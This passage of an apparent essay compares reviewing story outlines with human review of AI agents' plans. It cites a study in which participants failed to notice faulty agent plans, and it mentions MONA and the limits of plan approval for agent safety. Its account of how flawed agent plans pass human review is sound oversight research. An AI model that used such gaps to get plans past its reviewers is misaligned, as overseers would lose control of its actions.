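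Asking specific questions should help people review both story outlines and agents' plans. A reviewer of an outline might ask, "What is the twist, and which earlier event prepares it?" Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's plan might ask, "Which accounts will the agent pay, and what happens if a ticket is missing?" Such questions give the reviewer something to look for, which He and colleagues' participants mostly lacked. Another experiment would be needed to find out whether they would have made the participants more suspicious of the faulty plans.

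In the other direction, MONA could be used to reward a clue before its payoff, and the research checklists could be used to learn from published novels without treating their exact words as the only good answer. There is little evidence that either works for stories. The more immediate lesson from the fall in the scores of AI research ideas is that a high rating for a model's outline should be treated as a prediction of the story's quality until someone has read what the model writes from it.

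Numbers from one domain should not be applied to another. The validity that outline ratings need depends on how long novels take to read and on bad novels doing no harm. A plan check could be worthwhile at a much lower validity for an agent that handles money, while an agent that writes well-tested software might not need the check at all. The figures from mathematics don't apply to fiction either. Evidence that readers can pick good outlines would not show that an agent is safe once someone has approved its plan, because a model writing a novel can only write the next chapter.
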